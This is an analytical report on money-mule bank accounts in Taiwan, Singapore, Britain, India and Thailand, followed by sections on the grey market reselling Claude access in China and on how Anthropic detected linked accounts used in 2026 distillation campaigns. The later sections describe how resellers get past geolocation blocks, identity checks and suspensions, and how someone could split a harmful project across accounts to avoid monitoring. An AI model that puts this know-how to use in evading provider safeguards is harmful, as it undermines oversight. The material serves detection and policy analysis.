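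In *114年度埔金簡字第16號*, Taiwan's Nantou District Court (臺灣南投地方法院) convicted a defendant who had received only NT$1,000, about US$31, for handing over at least three accounts. The court sentenced the defendant, who had a legal-aid lawyer, to three months in prison, convertible into a fine at NT$1,000 a day. The full fine would be around NT$90,000, or ninety times the payment. The defendant presumably either did not know the likely sentence or did not expect to be caught.

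Some account holders are victims themselves. In an appeal to the city government of Taoyuan, 桃園市政府 (2025), a holder said that fraudsters posing as a bank employee, a police officer and a prosecutor had claimed the holder was a suspect in a money-laundering case and demanded secrecy, saying the investigation was confidential. The holder handed over the cards for accounts at six institutions, lost all the money in those accounts, and then received an official warning for having provided them. The city annulled the warning and told the police to decide again within 30 days.

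The Taipei High Administrative Court (臺北高等行政法院) reached a similar result in *113年度簡字第337號* (2025). In February 2025, it annulled a warning that police had issued in April 2024 to a holder whom fraudsters had tricked into handing over four accounts and the money in them. No penalty could have deterred either holder, because neither thought they were lending an account. Publicity about the law might have helped by teaching people that a real prosecutor never asks for a bank card.

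Few people get a warning overturned. The Taipei Times reports 3,937 complaints and appeals, equal to about 3% of all warnings, and an opposition legislator, Wang Hung-wei, said only about 1% of appeals had succeeded. The police could be right nearly every time, or most people could lack the time or money to appeal and face rules that favour the police when they do. Wang objected in particular that a warning stays in force even after prosecutors have decided not to charge the holder. An appeal must normally begin within 30 days of the warning, and a prosecutor may well take longer than that to decide.

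The Taichung police reply that a criminal case and a warning depend on different tests. Prosecutors must show that the holder intended a crime, whereas a warning depends on whether the holder gave up control of an account without a legitimate reason. A careless holder still harms the people whose money passes through the account, and the police regard looking after one's own account as a basic responsibility. They argue that if they excused everyone who found the restrictions inconvenient, criminals would have more accounts to use.

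Guidance from the Ministry of Justice protects some innocent people. A seller who gave out an account number to be paid for real goods, and then received stolen money, should not get a warning. Job applicants get less protection. The ministry considers that an honest employer needs only an account number, so an applicant who also gives out a password or verification code has no legitimate reason for doing so. The ministry takes the same view of people who let a supposed lender pass money through their account to improve their credit record. Someone who loses a card and does nothing about it for a long time may also receive a warning if a criminal uses the account.

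This reply is convincing for a holder who ignored obvious signs, but much less so for the holder in Taoyuan. The police seem to accept that handing over an account is not enough on its own. In February 2026 the Taichung department told its precincts to explain more fully what each holder had understood, and to consider the messages between the holder and the fraudsters.

Even a fair warning can have excessive consequences. 詹 supports the aim of keeping strangers from using other people's accounts, but questions whether the five-year period was based on any real assessment of risk. The same limits apply to someone who gave up one account in a moment of panic and to someone who sold several. In 2023 the FSC had argued for moderation on similar grounds. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2023), it wanted people on a watch list to be able to open restricted accounts for their wages,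 and feared that very strict supervision would lead banks to turn customers away.

Teo answered the objection for Singapore's government by saying that the offences were aimed at people who "blatantly" ignore safeguards. An account holder who suspected nothing has not been rash. But the negligence offence protects inexperienced people less, since they are the most likely to miss a warning sign that a reasonable adult would notice. The opposition politician Sylvia Lim, in *On the Computer Misuse Act*, nevertheless supported the reasons for the bills, stressing that victims seldom recover their money and that a retired person has little chance of earning it back.

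Taiwan's government has so far kept its approach. In August 2026 the cabinet approved further amendments to the Money Laundering Control Act that would define beneficial owners and let banks and cryptocurrency firms ask one another about customers. The summary in 謝 (2026), *政院通過《洗錢防制法》部分條文修正草案 強化犯罪打擊及金融秩序維護*, lists no change to Article 22.

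## Britain, India and Thailand: monitoring accounts after they are opened

South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore punish people who hand over their accounts. Britain instead makes banks pay part of the loss when one of their accounts receives money from a scam, which gives them a financial reason to find such accounts early. India's central bank has built a detection tool that banks can use for free. Thai banks froze accounts that stolen money had passed through, including those of innocent traders.

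### Britain's refund rule

The British rule covers authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. British consumers lost £460 million to these scams in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned. Better login security would not have prevented these losses, because the real customer makes the payment.

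Before October 2024, a scam victim's chance of a refund depended on her bank. In 2023, firms that had signed a voluntary code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, and most other firms refunded far less. The bank that received the money had duties under money-laundering law but generally paid none of the refund, so a scam payment into one of its accounts cost it little directly.

Since 7 October 2024, the victim's bank has normally had to refund her within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the receiving bank has had to pay half the cost. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse to refund a victim who did not take enough care. Neither exception applies if she was vulnerable in a way that made it hard to protect herself. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities when they pay into accounts within the UK.

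Suppose a victim sends £1,000 to an account that a student has rented out, ignoring the optional £100 deduction. Under the old code, the victim's bank might have refunded the full £1,000 while the student's bank paid nothing. Now each bank pays £500. If the person controlling the student's account collects ten such payments before the student's bank closes it, that bank owes £5,000. If the bank closes the account after the second payment, it owes £1,000. The bank can weigh the £4,000 it saves against the cost of better monitoring.

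The bank saves only half of the £8,000 that the later victims would have sent, so if it considers only its own costs, it will still spend less on monitoring than would be best for everyone. But bearing half the loss gives it a much stronger incentive than bearing none, and the PSR's *Practical insights for consumers and firms* justifies the split partly by saying that it encourages receiving banks to invest in detection.

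The student's bank owes the same £500 if a fraudster opened the account with a stolen passport. It can therefore spend its money on whichever control prevents more losses, at opening or later. Frontier Economics asked 23 payment firms what they had done since April 2023. The measures they most often reported for stopping incoming scam money were new monitoring and customer profiling, either developed in-house or from outside suppliers. Some had also improved controls earlier in the customer relationship, but the added friction for customers came mainly from monitoring and payment checks rather than onboarding.

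This supports the argument that monitoring deserves more effort, because the firms were free to choose which controls to improve and stood to lose money if they chose badly. But it shows where they saw the most room for improvement, not how much each control matters overall. The law already required them to check every new customer's identity, and they would have kept doing so whatever the refund rule required.

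In the United States, the bank that holds the mule account generally owes the victim no refund. Federal law protects consumers against transfers that someone else makes without their permission, but a victim who sends the money herself has usually authorised the payment, even if a fraudster lied to her about its purpose. American banks must also watch for money laundering, but a bank that misses the student's account does not automatically owe half of the victims' losses.

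Britain had also tried publicity. From October 2023 the PSR published figures on how much scam money firms sent and received, and how much they refunded. Firms told Frontier Economics that they used the figures mainly to compare themselves with competitors. Few mentioned them as a reason for spending money until asked. By contrast, one firm outside the old code described the refund rule as "the main driver behind the investment" in new detection models, payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money.

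### Whether the rule reduced fraud

In the first year of the rule, the value of APP scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million. Losses per £1 million sent also fell, from £181 to £116. Victims were still discovering recent scams, which could have made the fall look larger than it was, so Frontier Economics counted each scam on the day it happened and included only those that victims reported within six months.

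The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The best evidence that it caused the fall comes from differences between firms. Before the rule, the firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money received 25 to 40 times as much, relative to their total payments, as those with the lowest. Afterwards, the five firms with the highest rates cut them by 52% to 94%. Among the five with the lowest, the largest cut was 23%, and some did not improve.

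Frontier Economics concludes that the rule worked best where firms had the most to lose and the most room to improve. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because firms selected after an unusually bad period tend to do better in the next one. Weak firms may also have been catching up under pressure from supervisors. But cuts of more than half at all five firms are hard to explain by chance alone, and the firms' reasons for investing also suggest that the rule helped. The PSR's evaluators say only that the rule was at least partly responsible, although the PSR announced that losses had fallen by £73 million "due to the policy".

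Some fraud seems to have moved to payments outside the rule, sent to destinations where no receiving bank has to contribute to a refund. Losses to scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from around £59 million to £153 million, although they had been growing since before the rule. Similarly, France's supervisor saw criminal money move between banks when some of them improved their controls.

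The estimate of the rule's overall benefit depends heavily on this displacement. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which reduces the £73 million fall to a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then adds £18 million for scams that victims have probably not reported yet. If the rule also caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. The benefit is larger if fraud would have grown without the rule. None of these figures includes the harm to honest customers whose payments or accounts banks blocked by mistake, which would reduce the benefit.

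Later figures show that victims are getting their money back, but it is less clear from them whether fraud is still down. According to the PSR (2026), firms refunded £316 million between October 2024 and March 2026, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims. They closed 82% of all claims within five business days. The refund rate across all APP scams is lower, at 65% in the evaluation, because it includes payments the rule does not cover, such as many of those to cryptocurrency exchanges.

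Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, for the first half of 2026. APP losses were £316 million (coincidentally the same sum as the refunds), up 22% from a year earlier, and cases rose by 25%. UK Finance includes international payments and larger companies, and in its annual figures it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. Investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so some of these losses may date from before the rule. But the number of scam payments was already rising again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in low-value scams, so the first-year fall may not have lasted.

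Critics of refunds worry that customers will take less care if they expect to get their money back. Firms have rejected only about 3% of claims on the grounds of carelessness, and the PSR sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. The rejection rate is weak evidence, because firms told Frontier Economics that they found the test for carelessness hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. Low awareness of the refund rule is a better reason to doubt the worry, since only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about it.

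The incentive also depends on receiving firms paying their half. They had paid victims' banks more than £74 million by June 2025, but only 67% of them paid within the five-day limit. Some told the PSR that difficulties with the payment process had delayed them and that they were not refusing to pay.

The cost falls unevenly too. For most firms in the evaluation, refund payments fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one firm they rose by 2.6% of revenue. A small bank that attracts a disproportionate number of mule accounts has the strongest reason to improve its monitoring but may be least able to pay for it.

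### How fast the money moves, and what banks tell each other

Criminals sometimes leave money in a mule's account for no more than 15 minutes, according to a report on British fraud carried by The Republic of Agora (2025). Few victims will have noticed the fraud by then. A bank that waits for a complaint before closing the account may protect later victims, but it will usually be too late to save the first victim's money. Since the refund rule began, victims' banks have recovered only 16% of the value of qualifying claims.

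A bank can respond faster if its software checks each payment as it arrives and holds the next outgoing one when something looks wrong. Some British firms have added such holds. They have done less to stop money moving between mule accounts, perhaps partly because the refund rule splits the cost between the victim's bank and the bank that received her payment. If the student's controller forwards the £1,000 to a second mule account at a third bank, that bank has helped the money disappear but owes none of the refund, so it has less incentive to act.

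The third bank would also do better if it knew what the other two knew. British banks can share part of this information through the National Fraud Database, where a firm can file the name of a customer it has caught. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, examined how they used it. Its *Firms’ use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* reports that 25 firms removed 194,084 money mules between January 2022 and September 2023 but reported only 37% of them to the database. Another bank could not have found the other 122,000 or so there.

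According to Professional Security, one firm reported only 6% of its mules, while some others reported most of theirs. Some firms had policies of not reporting certain age groups, attempted frauds or small losses. To record a mule in the database, a firm must also show that the mule knew what they were doing. This protects a job applicant deceived by a fraudster from a record that could affect her at other banks, but it also means that the next bank gets no warning about her, even if the same fraudster approaches her again.

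A shared record could avoid some of this conflict by listing suspect accounts without naming their holders, as the new French file does. But a bank needs information about the person to recognise an applicant who sold her last account, and she then needs a way to correct that information.

Firms gave Frontier Economics several reasons for still sharing too little information in real time. A shared system is of little use until most banks have joined, and a small firm may pay more to join than it expects to save. Efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled. The refund rule has encouraged firms to cooperate on individual cases, but it has not solved the lack of real-time sharing, because much of the benefit from one bank's warning goes to other banks and their customers.

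### India's MuleHunter.AI

The Reserve Bank of India has concentrated on giving banks a better tool for detecting mule accounts. Its technology subsidiary, the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH), developed a machine-learning system called MuleHunter.AI, which the then governor announced on 6 December 2024. The RBIH (2025) describes mule accounts as often operated by "unsuspecting individuals", so the tool has to find accounts whose holders may not know they are doing anything wrong.

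MuleHunter.AI looks for suspicious patterns in transactions, according to CDO Magazine's *Reserve Bank of India Launches MuleHunter.AI to Fight Fraud* (2024). The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub (RBIH) tried it at two state-owned banks before the launch. For example, a rented account might receive one salary payment a month for three years, then start to receive twenty payments a day from strangers, with the money leaving within minutes. The holder's passport would be the same as before, but the new pattern could reveal that someone else is using the account. The software has less to compare when an account is new, and a patient controller who moves small sums would be harder to notice.

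By August 2025, five banks were using the tool: AU Small Finance Bank, Bank of Baroda, Bank of India, Canara Bank and Punjab National Bank. At least 15 more planned to adopt it within two months, and the Reserve Bank was not charging them for now (Asia Insurance Post, *15 more banks to implement RBI’s MuleHunter in next 2 months*, 2025). The Reserve Bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, later said the Reserve Bank was very close to its target of 20 banks. But in May 2026 the government's financial services secretary was still urging banks to adopt the tool quickly (Angel One, *Banks Urged to Adopt MuleHunter AI for Curbing Cyber Fraud*, 2026). Even when the tool is free, a bank must connect it to its own systems and employ people to investigate what it finds.

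A senior Reserve Bank official said that Canara Bank had reached 95% accuracy in detecting mule accounts with the tool, according to Moneycontrol. Malhotra said the tool was detecting 20,000 mule accounts a month, according to EaseMoney. Both figures come from public remarks, with no published test to support them, and neither is enough to judge how well the tool works.

"Accuracy" could mean that the software catches 95% of mule accounts, that 95% of the accounts it flags are mules, or that it classifies 95% of all accounts correctly. The third would be unimpressive, because mules are so rare that software that never flagged any account would score higher. If the second is what was meant, and every bank did as well as Canara, 20,000 detections a month would include 1,000 honest customers.

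The monthly total has a similar weakness. It could rise because the tool improved, because more banks joined or because there were more mules to find. It also does not show what the banks did next, which matters because asking a customer about an odd payment harms her much less than closing her account.

A useful test would have investigators check a random sample of accounts, including some that the software had passed as normal, to establish which were mule accounts. The sample would need to be large, because mule accounts are rare. The results would show what share of mule accounts the software misses and what share of its warnings are wrong. If the investigators also recorded how each mule account came about, the results could show whether the software is better at finding rented accounts or accounts in stolen names, a distinction missing from both official claims.

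### Innocent customers and the Thai freezes

British banks and other financial firms ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial crime reasons in 2024/25, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). That was ten times as many as in 2016/17. Most of the increase came before the refund rule, and the total includes financial crime other than muling. Credit Connect's *Financial firms shut hundreds of thousands of suspected money mule accounts* (2026) reports that organised criminals were still moving money despite the closures.

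The total does not show how many of these customers were innocent. If firms were wrong about only 2% of them, around 9,000 people or businesses would have wrongly lost an account in one year. A person who loses an account may be unable to receive wages or pay rent until she finds another bank.

The refund rule does little to discourage such mistakes. In the earlier example, the student's bank owes £500 for each £1,000 payment it fails to stop. If it closes an honest student's account, it owes her nothing under the rule and loses only a customer who probably earned it very little. When the evidence is doubtful, closing the account is often cheaper for the bank, even if it is worse overall. Some firms and other interested parties warned Frontier Economics that payment firms might stop serving higher-risk customers altogether.

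Events in Thailand in 2025 showed how such mistakes can affect people who have had no dealings with a fraudster. The government had issued an emergency decree on technology crime in 2023, which it amended in April 2025. The decree allows banks to share information about suspicious payments and to suspend transactions briefly while the police decide whether to act. It also makes it a crime to lend out a bank account for fraud. When a victim reported a scam, the decree allowed banks to follow her money from one account to the next and freeze accounts along the route.

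This method is fast, and it reaches the second and third mule accounts that the British rule tends to miss. It can also reach anyone who sold something to a mule. Suppose the controller of a mule account spends 500 baht of stolen money at an online clothes shop. The shopkeeper has sent the clothes and cannot know where the money came from, but her account is next in the chain. If the bank freezes the whole account, she may lose the use of 80,000 baht because of that sale.

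In September 2025, online sellers and small traders complained that banks had frozen their accounts in this way. Some shops stopped taking transfers and asked for cash, and worried customers withdrew their savings. The freezes therefore also harmed people whose own accounts were never frozen, because a payment system is less useful when honest traders are afraid to accept transfers from strangers.

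The Bank of Thailand (the central bank) and the police responded by changing the procedure. Banks were to hold only the suspect sum where possible, leaving the rest of the account usable, and the authorities promised to release innocent holders' money more quickly. In the example, the shopkeeper would temporarily lose access to 500 baht but could still pay her suppliers with the other 79,500.

Mistakenly holding one payment does less harm than mistakenly restricting a whole account, so a bank can reasonably hold a suspect payment sooner and on weaker evidence. That speed matters when the money may be gone in 15 minutes. But if the account really is a mule account, holding only that payment lets its controller go on collecting money from new victims. A bank could first hold the suspect payment, then restrict the whole account only once it has further evidence, such as several unrelated victims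 or a sudden change in how the holder uses it.

The account holder also needs a contact who can review her evidence and lift the restriction. A shopkeeper can produce an order and a delivery receipt within an hour, but she may not be able to keep trading through an appeal that lasts weeks. Taiwan's appeals against official warnings take that long, but a delay does less harm when the decision concerns someone's past conduct than when it blocks money she needs today. Banks would have more reason to respond quickly if a regulator made them compensate customers for unreasonable delays, much as British banks must now pay when they let a scam payment through.

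## The resale of Claude access in China

Anthropic does not sell Claude in mainland China, so many people there buy access from proxy resellers, which forward customers' requests to the model through accounts registered abroad. Unlike the mule accounts in the bank cases, which carried stolen money, these accounts are often used for ordinary work, such as writing software.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks as the reason for excluding these regions. One risk is that the authorities there can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services. Anthropic also acknowledges that companies from excluded regions kept gaining access, for example through foreign subsidiaries.

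Demand for Claude has stayed strong. In *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* (2026), WIRED reports that academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies preferred Claude to domestic models for writing code. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told WIRED that the company uses a range of detection systems, including identity verification, and has worked to find and disrupt proxy networks.

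The fullest account of the market is *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in May. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, drew on public discussions among developers, informal conversations and desk research. These sources are good evidence of how the sellers organise themselves and what they charge, but weaker evidence of how much they sell.

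### Suppliers, resellers and customers

Chinese developers call the resellers "transfer stations". According to Qian, they rely on merchants who register or acquire accounts in bulk, and on others who supply phone numbers and payment cards. The reseller takes payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, replaces accounts as Anthropic suspends them, and runs the server that forwards requests. Its customers include individual developers, companies, app makers, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale and sell to individuals.

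Almost nobody runs the whole chain. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard 2026), a post on Vectoral's company blog, describes another layer between the account merchants and the resellers. Operators in this layer pool dozens or hundreds of accounts and sell access to the pool as a single service. Many also run their own reseller.

A student in Chengdu might therefore buy Claude access from a seller on the shopping site Taobao, who buys it from a reseller. The reseller buys it from a pool, whose operator bought the account from a merchant. The student and the account holder would never have heard of each other. If Anthropic drives one reseller out of business, the merchant can supply another and the student can switch to it.

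Estimates of the market's size are poor. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to Claude and other models, but the count comes from a single occupant. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) mentions tens of thousands of such businesses nationwide. IANS took that number from a Korean newspaper, which drew on The Information, and does not explain how it was estimated.

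Some Claude use in China does not involve resellers. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, people familiar with the matter said that Ant Financial gave employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to the company's Singapore entity. Chongluadao (2026), a Vietnamese anti-fraud organisation, describes a simpler trade in which people buy ready-made Claude accounts on shopping sites or through the messaging app Telegram and use them directly.

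*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) found resellers still advertising openly in November 2026. China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, but Qian writes that most resellers skip this without punishment, though larger ones run more risk. She also thinks the Chinese government is not especially motivated to keep its developers away from American models. The main threat to a reseller in Beijing is therefore enforcement by Anthropic, in San Francisco, rather than by the local police, who are a concern for someone collecting bank cards in Seoul.

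### How the prices could be so low

AI companies charge API customers by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. Resellers usually charge about 1 yuan for tokens that would cost $1 from Anthropic. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of about 86%, within the 70–90% range that Qian gives as typical.

Lenhard found even lower prices. Among the 49 resellers he tracks, the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94% to 98%. One package cost 425 yuan (about $60) for usage officially priced at $3,333. These are the extremes of his list, and sellers can advertise any discount if customers can't check what they receive.

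Developers in China explain the prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning that the reseller earns money from the same customer in three ways, by selling access it obtained cheaply, delivering less than the customer paid for, and selling records of what the customer typed.

Resellers can offer cheap access by sharing a subscription. Anthropic's most expensive individual plan costs a flat $200 a month, and a heavy user can get far more out of it than $200 would buy through the API. A reseller can divide one plan among several customers and charge each by the token. At 1 yuan per dollar of tokens, it recovers the $200 once its customers have used about $1,400 worth at official prices. At the price of Lenhard's $3,333 package, they would have to use about $11,000 worth. Sharing alone could plausibly support the usual price if the plan's limits are generous enough, but the cheapest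 offers probably need another source of income or a supply of accounts that cost almost nothing.

Qian lists several more sources of cheap access. Some customers sell quota they have paid for but do not need. Suppliers also exploit discounts for companies and universities, or register many accounts to collect the small free credit that comes with each. Criminals pay for other accounts with stolen cards, though Qian says it is difficult to verify how large a share these make up. IANS adds that resellers have responded to tighter controls by setting up shell companies abroad, which sign business contracts with Anthropic or with Amazon's cloud service.

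These sources differ in whose name is on the account:

| Source of access | Account holder on record | Type of account |
|---|---|---|
| Unused quota from a paying customer | The customer, correctly identified | Rented |
| One subscription split among several users | The reseller, a recruit or an invented person | Could be any type |
| Many accounts opened for free credit | Often unclear | Invented, stolen or rented |
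| Accounts paid for with stolen cards | Often unclear | The card is stolen, but the identity may not be |
| Business contract with a shell company | The company | Nominee, if it hides who controls it |

Nobody has published figures on how much of the supply is rented, fake or stolen, and some of it may be none of the three. For example, a reseller living in Singapore might subscribe in her own name and split the plan among ten customers in Shanghai. An identity check would find nothing wrong, because she both holds and controls the account and hides only that she has customers.

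The third source of income, the sale of records, has the least evidence behind it. Every question and answer passes through the reseller's server, where the operator can keep a copy. Records of programmers working with Claude on real problems would be valuable for distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Several developers said on public forums that resale only attracts customers and that the real profit comes from the records.

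Qian writes that whether resellers systematically collect and sell these records, and to whom, "remains unverified". She later writes that customers' data "demonstrably" reaches buyers, which is a stronger claim than her evidence supports. She points to collections of Claude's outputs on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, but nobody has traced them to a reseller. Prices below cost would fit the theory that resellers sell the records, but they would fit equally well with stolen cards, or with a reseller that charges for Claude and supplies something cheaper.

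### What the customers receive

A customer who asks for Anthropic's best model cannot see which model the reseller used. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, investigated this in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They searched the published code of papers from two AI conferences for unofficial services that claimed to provide well-known models, then looked for other projects that used the same services. They found 17 services, which had been used in 187 papers. Fifteen of the services were run by individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity, and four had closed by the time the team finished writing.

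The team tested three of the 17 services, choosing popular ones that offered a wide range of models. It sent the same questions to eight models, none of them Claude, through each of the three services, which gave 24 combinations of service and model. It also sent the questions to each model through the official service.

In the most striking result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service but only about 37% through the three resellers. Qian cites these numbers as evidence of widespread model swapping among 17 proxies, but the medical test covered only three and does not show a swap. Zhang and colleagues also tried to identify the model from its answers to a fixed set of questions, a method called fingerprinting, and the results matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. They suspect that the resellers ran the right model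 but limited its reasoning before it answered, which would save money. The three scores were almost identical, so the services may have shared a supplier or a setting.

The better evidence for swapping is that the fingerprint pointed to the wrong model in 11 of the 24 combinations. The method was right 96% of the time on test systems whose true model the researchers knew, so errors probably don't explain most of the 11 mismatches. Four of the mismatches don't suggest that customers were cheated, because the answers matched a larger or newer model from the same company. In four others, the answers matched small, freely available models from a different developer, which would be much cheaper to run.

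Even some of those four are puzzling. Two services that sold OpenAI's GPT-5 seemed to be running a small Chinese model, yet their scores on a hard mathematics competition were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official ones. A model that small should have done far worse. The method may have misidentified the substitute, or the resellers may have sent only some requests to a cheaper model.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later test, did include Claude. The researchers bought access to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra from 20 resellers with English-language websites. Answers differed measurably from the official ones at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that did not. If price made no difference, a gap that wide would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between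 price and accuracy, but both samples were too small to settle the question.

Some customers also paid for tokens they had not knowingly used. Five of the resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of the five and confirmed that it charged for the excess. That reseller might have added hidden instructions to each request or inflated the count. Qian also mentions an innocent cause of extra cost. A reseller that keeps changing accounts loses the discount Anthropic gives on text it has recently processed.

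Wu and colleagues left out services without an English interface and sent every request from the United States, so their 20 resellers are not a sample of the Chinese market. Their results show that the practices Chinese developers complain about are feasible and occur elsewhere. A reseller's sales are therefore a poor guide to how much its customers use Claude. If the reseller secretly sends a request to a cheaper Chinese model, the request never reaches Claude and there is no hidden user for Anthropic to find.

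### What Anthropic sees, and what a suspension achieves

Suppose a reseller has 200 customers and 20 accounts, and its server sends each request through whichever account has room. One customer's afternoon of work may be spread over several accounts, and each account carries parts of dozens of customers' work. Anthropic receives the text of each request, the account it came through and the network address of the reseller's server. Customers pay the reseller, so Anthropic never receives their payment details.

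If Anthropic suspends one of the accounts, the other 19 keep working, and Qian writes that suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. Anthropic also learns nothing new about the 200 people. Its records name the account holder, who may be a recruit, an invented person or the reseller. Only the reseller's records could identify the customers, and Anthropic has no power to demand those records. A bank that closes a mule account is better placed because it still has a list of the accounts that sent or received the money.

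A reseller still loses whatever it paid for a suspended account. If replacements became expensive enough, it would have to raise its prices or cheat its customers more. Osawa wrote in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that the identity checks Anthropic introduced for some users in April 2026 might soon make access much harder for Chinese businesses. Two months later, Lenhard was still finding discounts of more than 90%. Without prices from before April, it is impossible to tell whether the checks had made access more expensive.

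Qian goes too far in arguing that resellers also undermine monitoring because they, rather than the American companies, control how the model runs for these customers. Anthropic can still examine any request that actually reaches Claude and refuse to help with something dangerous, whoever sent it, but it loses the ability to connect one person's requests. Qian is more convincing when she warns that someone could spread a harmful project across accounts until no single request looked alarming. Anthropic can look for patterns that link accounts, and in February 2026 it reported a proxy network of more than 20,000 of them, but one careful person among thousands of programmers would leave a much fainter pattern.

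*Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026) reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, about one in nine. One Chinese user had kept his account for more than a year and expected to lose it for being in China. He lost it because Anthropic's system classified him as under 18.

Anthropic also disclosed, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came from customers it later found to be violating its terms. 袁 calculates this at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion and assumes that Chinese users account for much of it. The prospectus figure covers violations of every kind in every country, so it does not measure the size of the Chinese market. It also excludes any resellers that Anthropic has not caught.

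### The people who lend their identities

Qian reports that agents recruit people in lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America, reportedly for pay, to complete identity checks for accounts that others will use. She bases this on informal conversations and desk research and does not estimate how many people are involved. She cites a precedent in Worldcoin, a project that scans people's eyes to prove they are human. Dealers sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30, and those scanned presumably received less.

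A recruit who passes an identity check for Claude is much like a student who opens a bank account to sell it, but the recruit may have less to lose. The student needs a bank, and in Taiwan she could lose online banking for five years. A recruit who never intended to use Claude loses nothing when Anthropic bans her. She is more like a migrant worker who sells his Taiwanese bank account when he leaves for home, except that she may never have been to the country where her account is used.

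The recruit's own risk comes from the images the agent keeps, because she cannot change her face the way a student can cancel a bank card. Qian warns that dealers could reuse the images to open bank accounts, invent employment records or make deepfakes, and that the recruit would bear the legal and reputational consequences. Qian describes this as a possibility and gives no case in which it followed from a Claude account.

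If a dealer used the recruit's documents to open a bank account and a fraud victim's money passed through it, she could find it very hard to clear her name. The bank's records would lead to her, and her best defence would be that she sold her identity for a different purpose. Under a law like Singapore's, which punishes negligence, a court might hold even that against her. Someone whose documents the dealer had stolen would have a better defence, but would have received no payment and might not learn of the account until the police called.

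Stricter checks by AI companies could add to this harm by making suppliers rely more on real people. Those who accept a few dollars for the use of their face are likely to be the least able to deal with the consequences.

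## The 2026 distillation campaigns: how linked accounts were found

Some of the demand for resold access to Claude comes from AI companies that want training data. Distillation lets them copy some of a stronger model's abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor distils their models without permission.

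A large distillation campaign needs many answers, so the companies accused of running these campaigns spread their requests over hundreds or thousands of accounts. Anthropic found several campaigns by noticing what those accounts had in common.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies. Together, the companies used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and a reply.

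| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis and image recognition |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

The companies reached Claude through proxy resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say which company used this network, or whether the network's accounts are among the 24,000.

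### How the accounts gave themselves away

Anthropic published an approximation of a typical request, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". A consultant or a student could easily send the same request. Anthropic became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

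Anthropic lists the signals it used but not the order in which it used them. To see how they could fit together, suppose 400 accounts each send 50 versions of the analyst request in a week.

1. **Repeated requests.** Software that compares accounts finds 20,000 requests with nearly the same structure. Fifty requests would be an ordinary week for one analyst, so no single account looks odd. But a popular template or a university course could also produce this much repetition.
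2. **Shared payment methods.** The 400 accounts turn out to use only 12 payment cards. Students who had copied a template would pay with their own cards. A company might put 400 employees on a few cards, though it would usually register them as one organisation.
3. **Matching hours.** The accounts start and stop together, and when one goes quiet another takes over its share of the work. Four hundred employees would not divide their work so neatly, but software would.
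4. **Request metadata.** This is the information that accompanies a request, such as its time and network address, as opposed to its text. Investigators use it to look for a common operator.
5. **Information from other companies.** A second AI company has seen the same operator behave in the same way on its own service, which makes a coincidence less likely.

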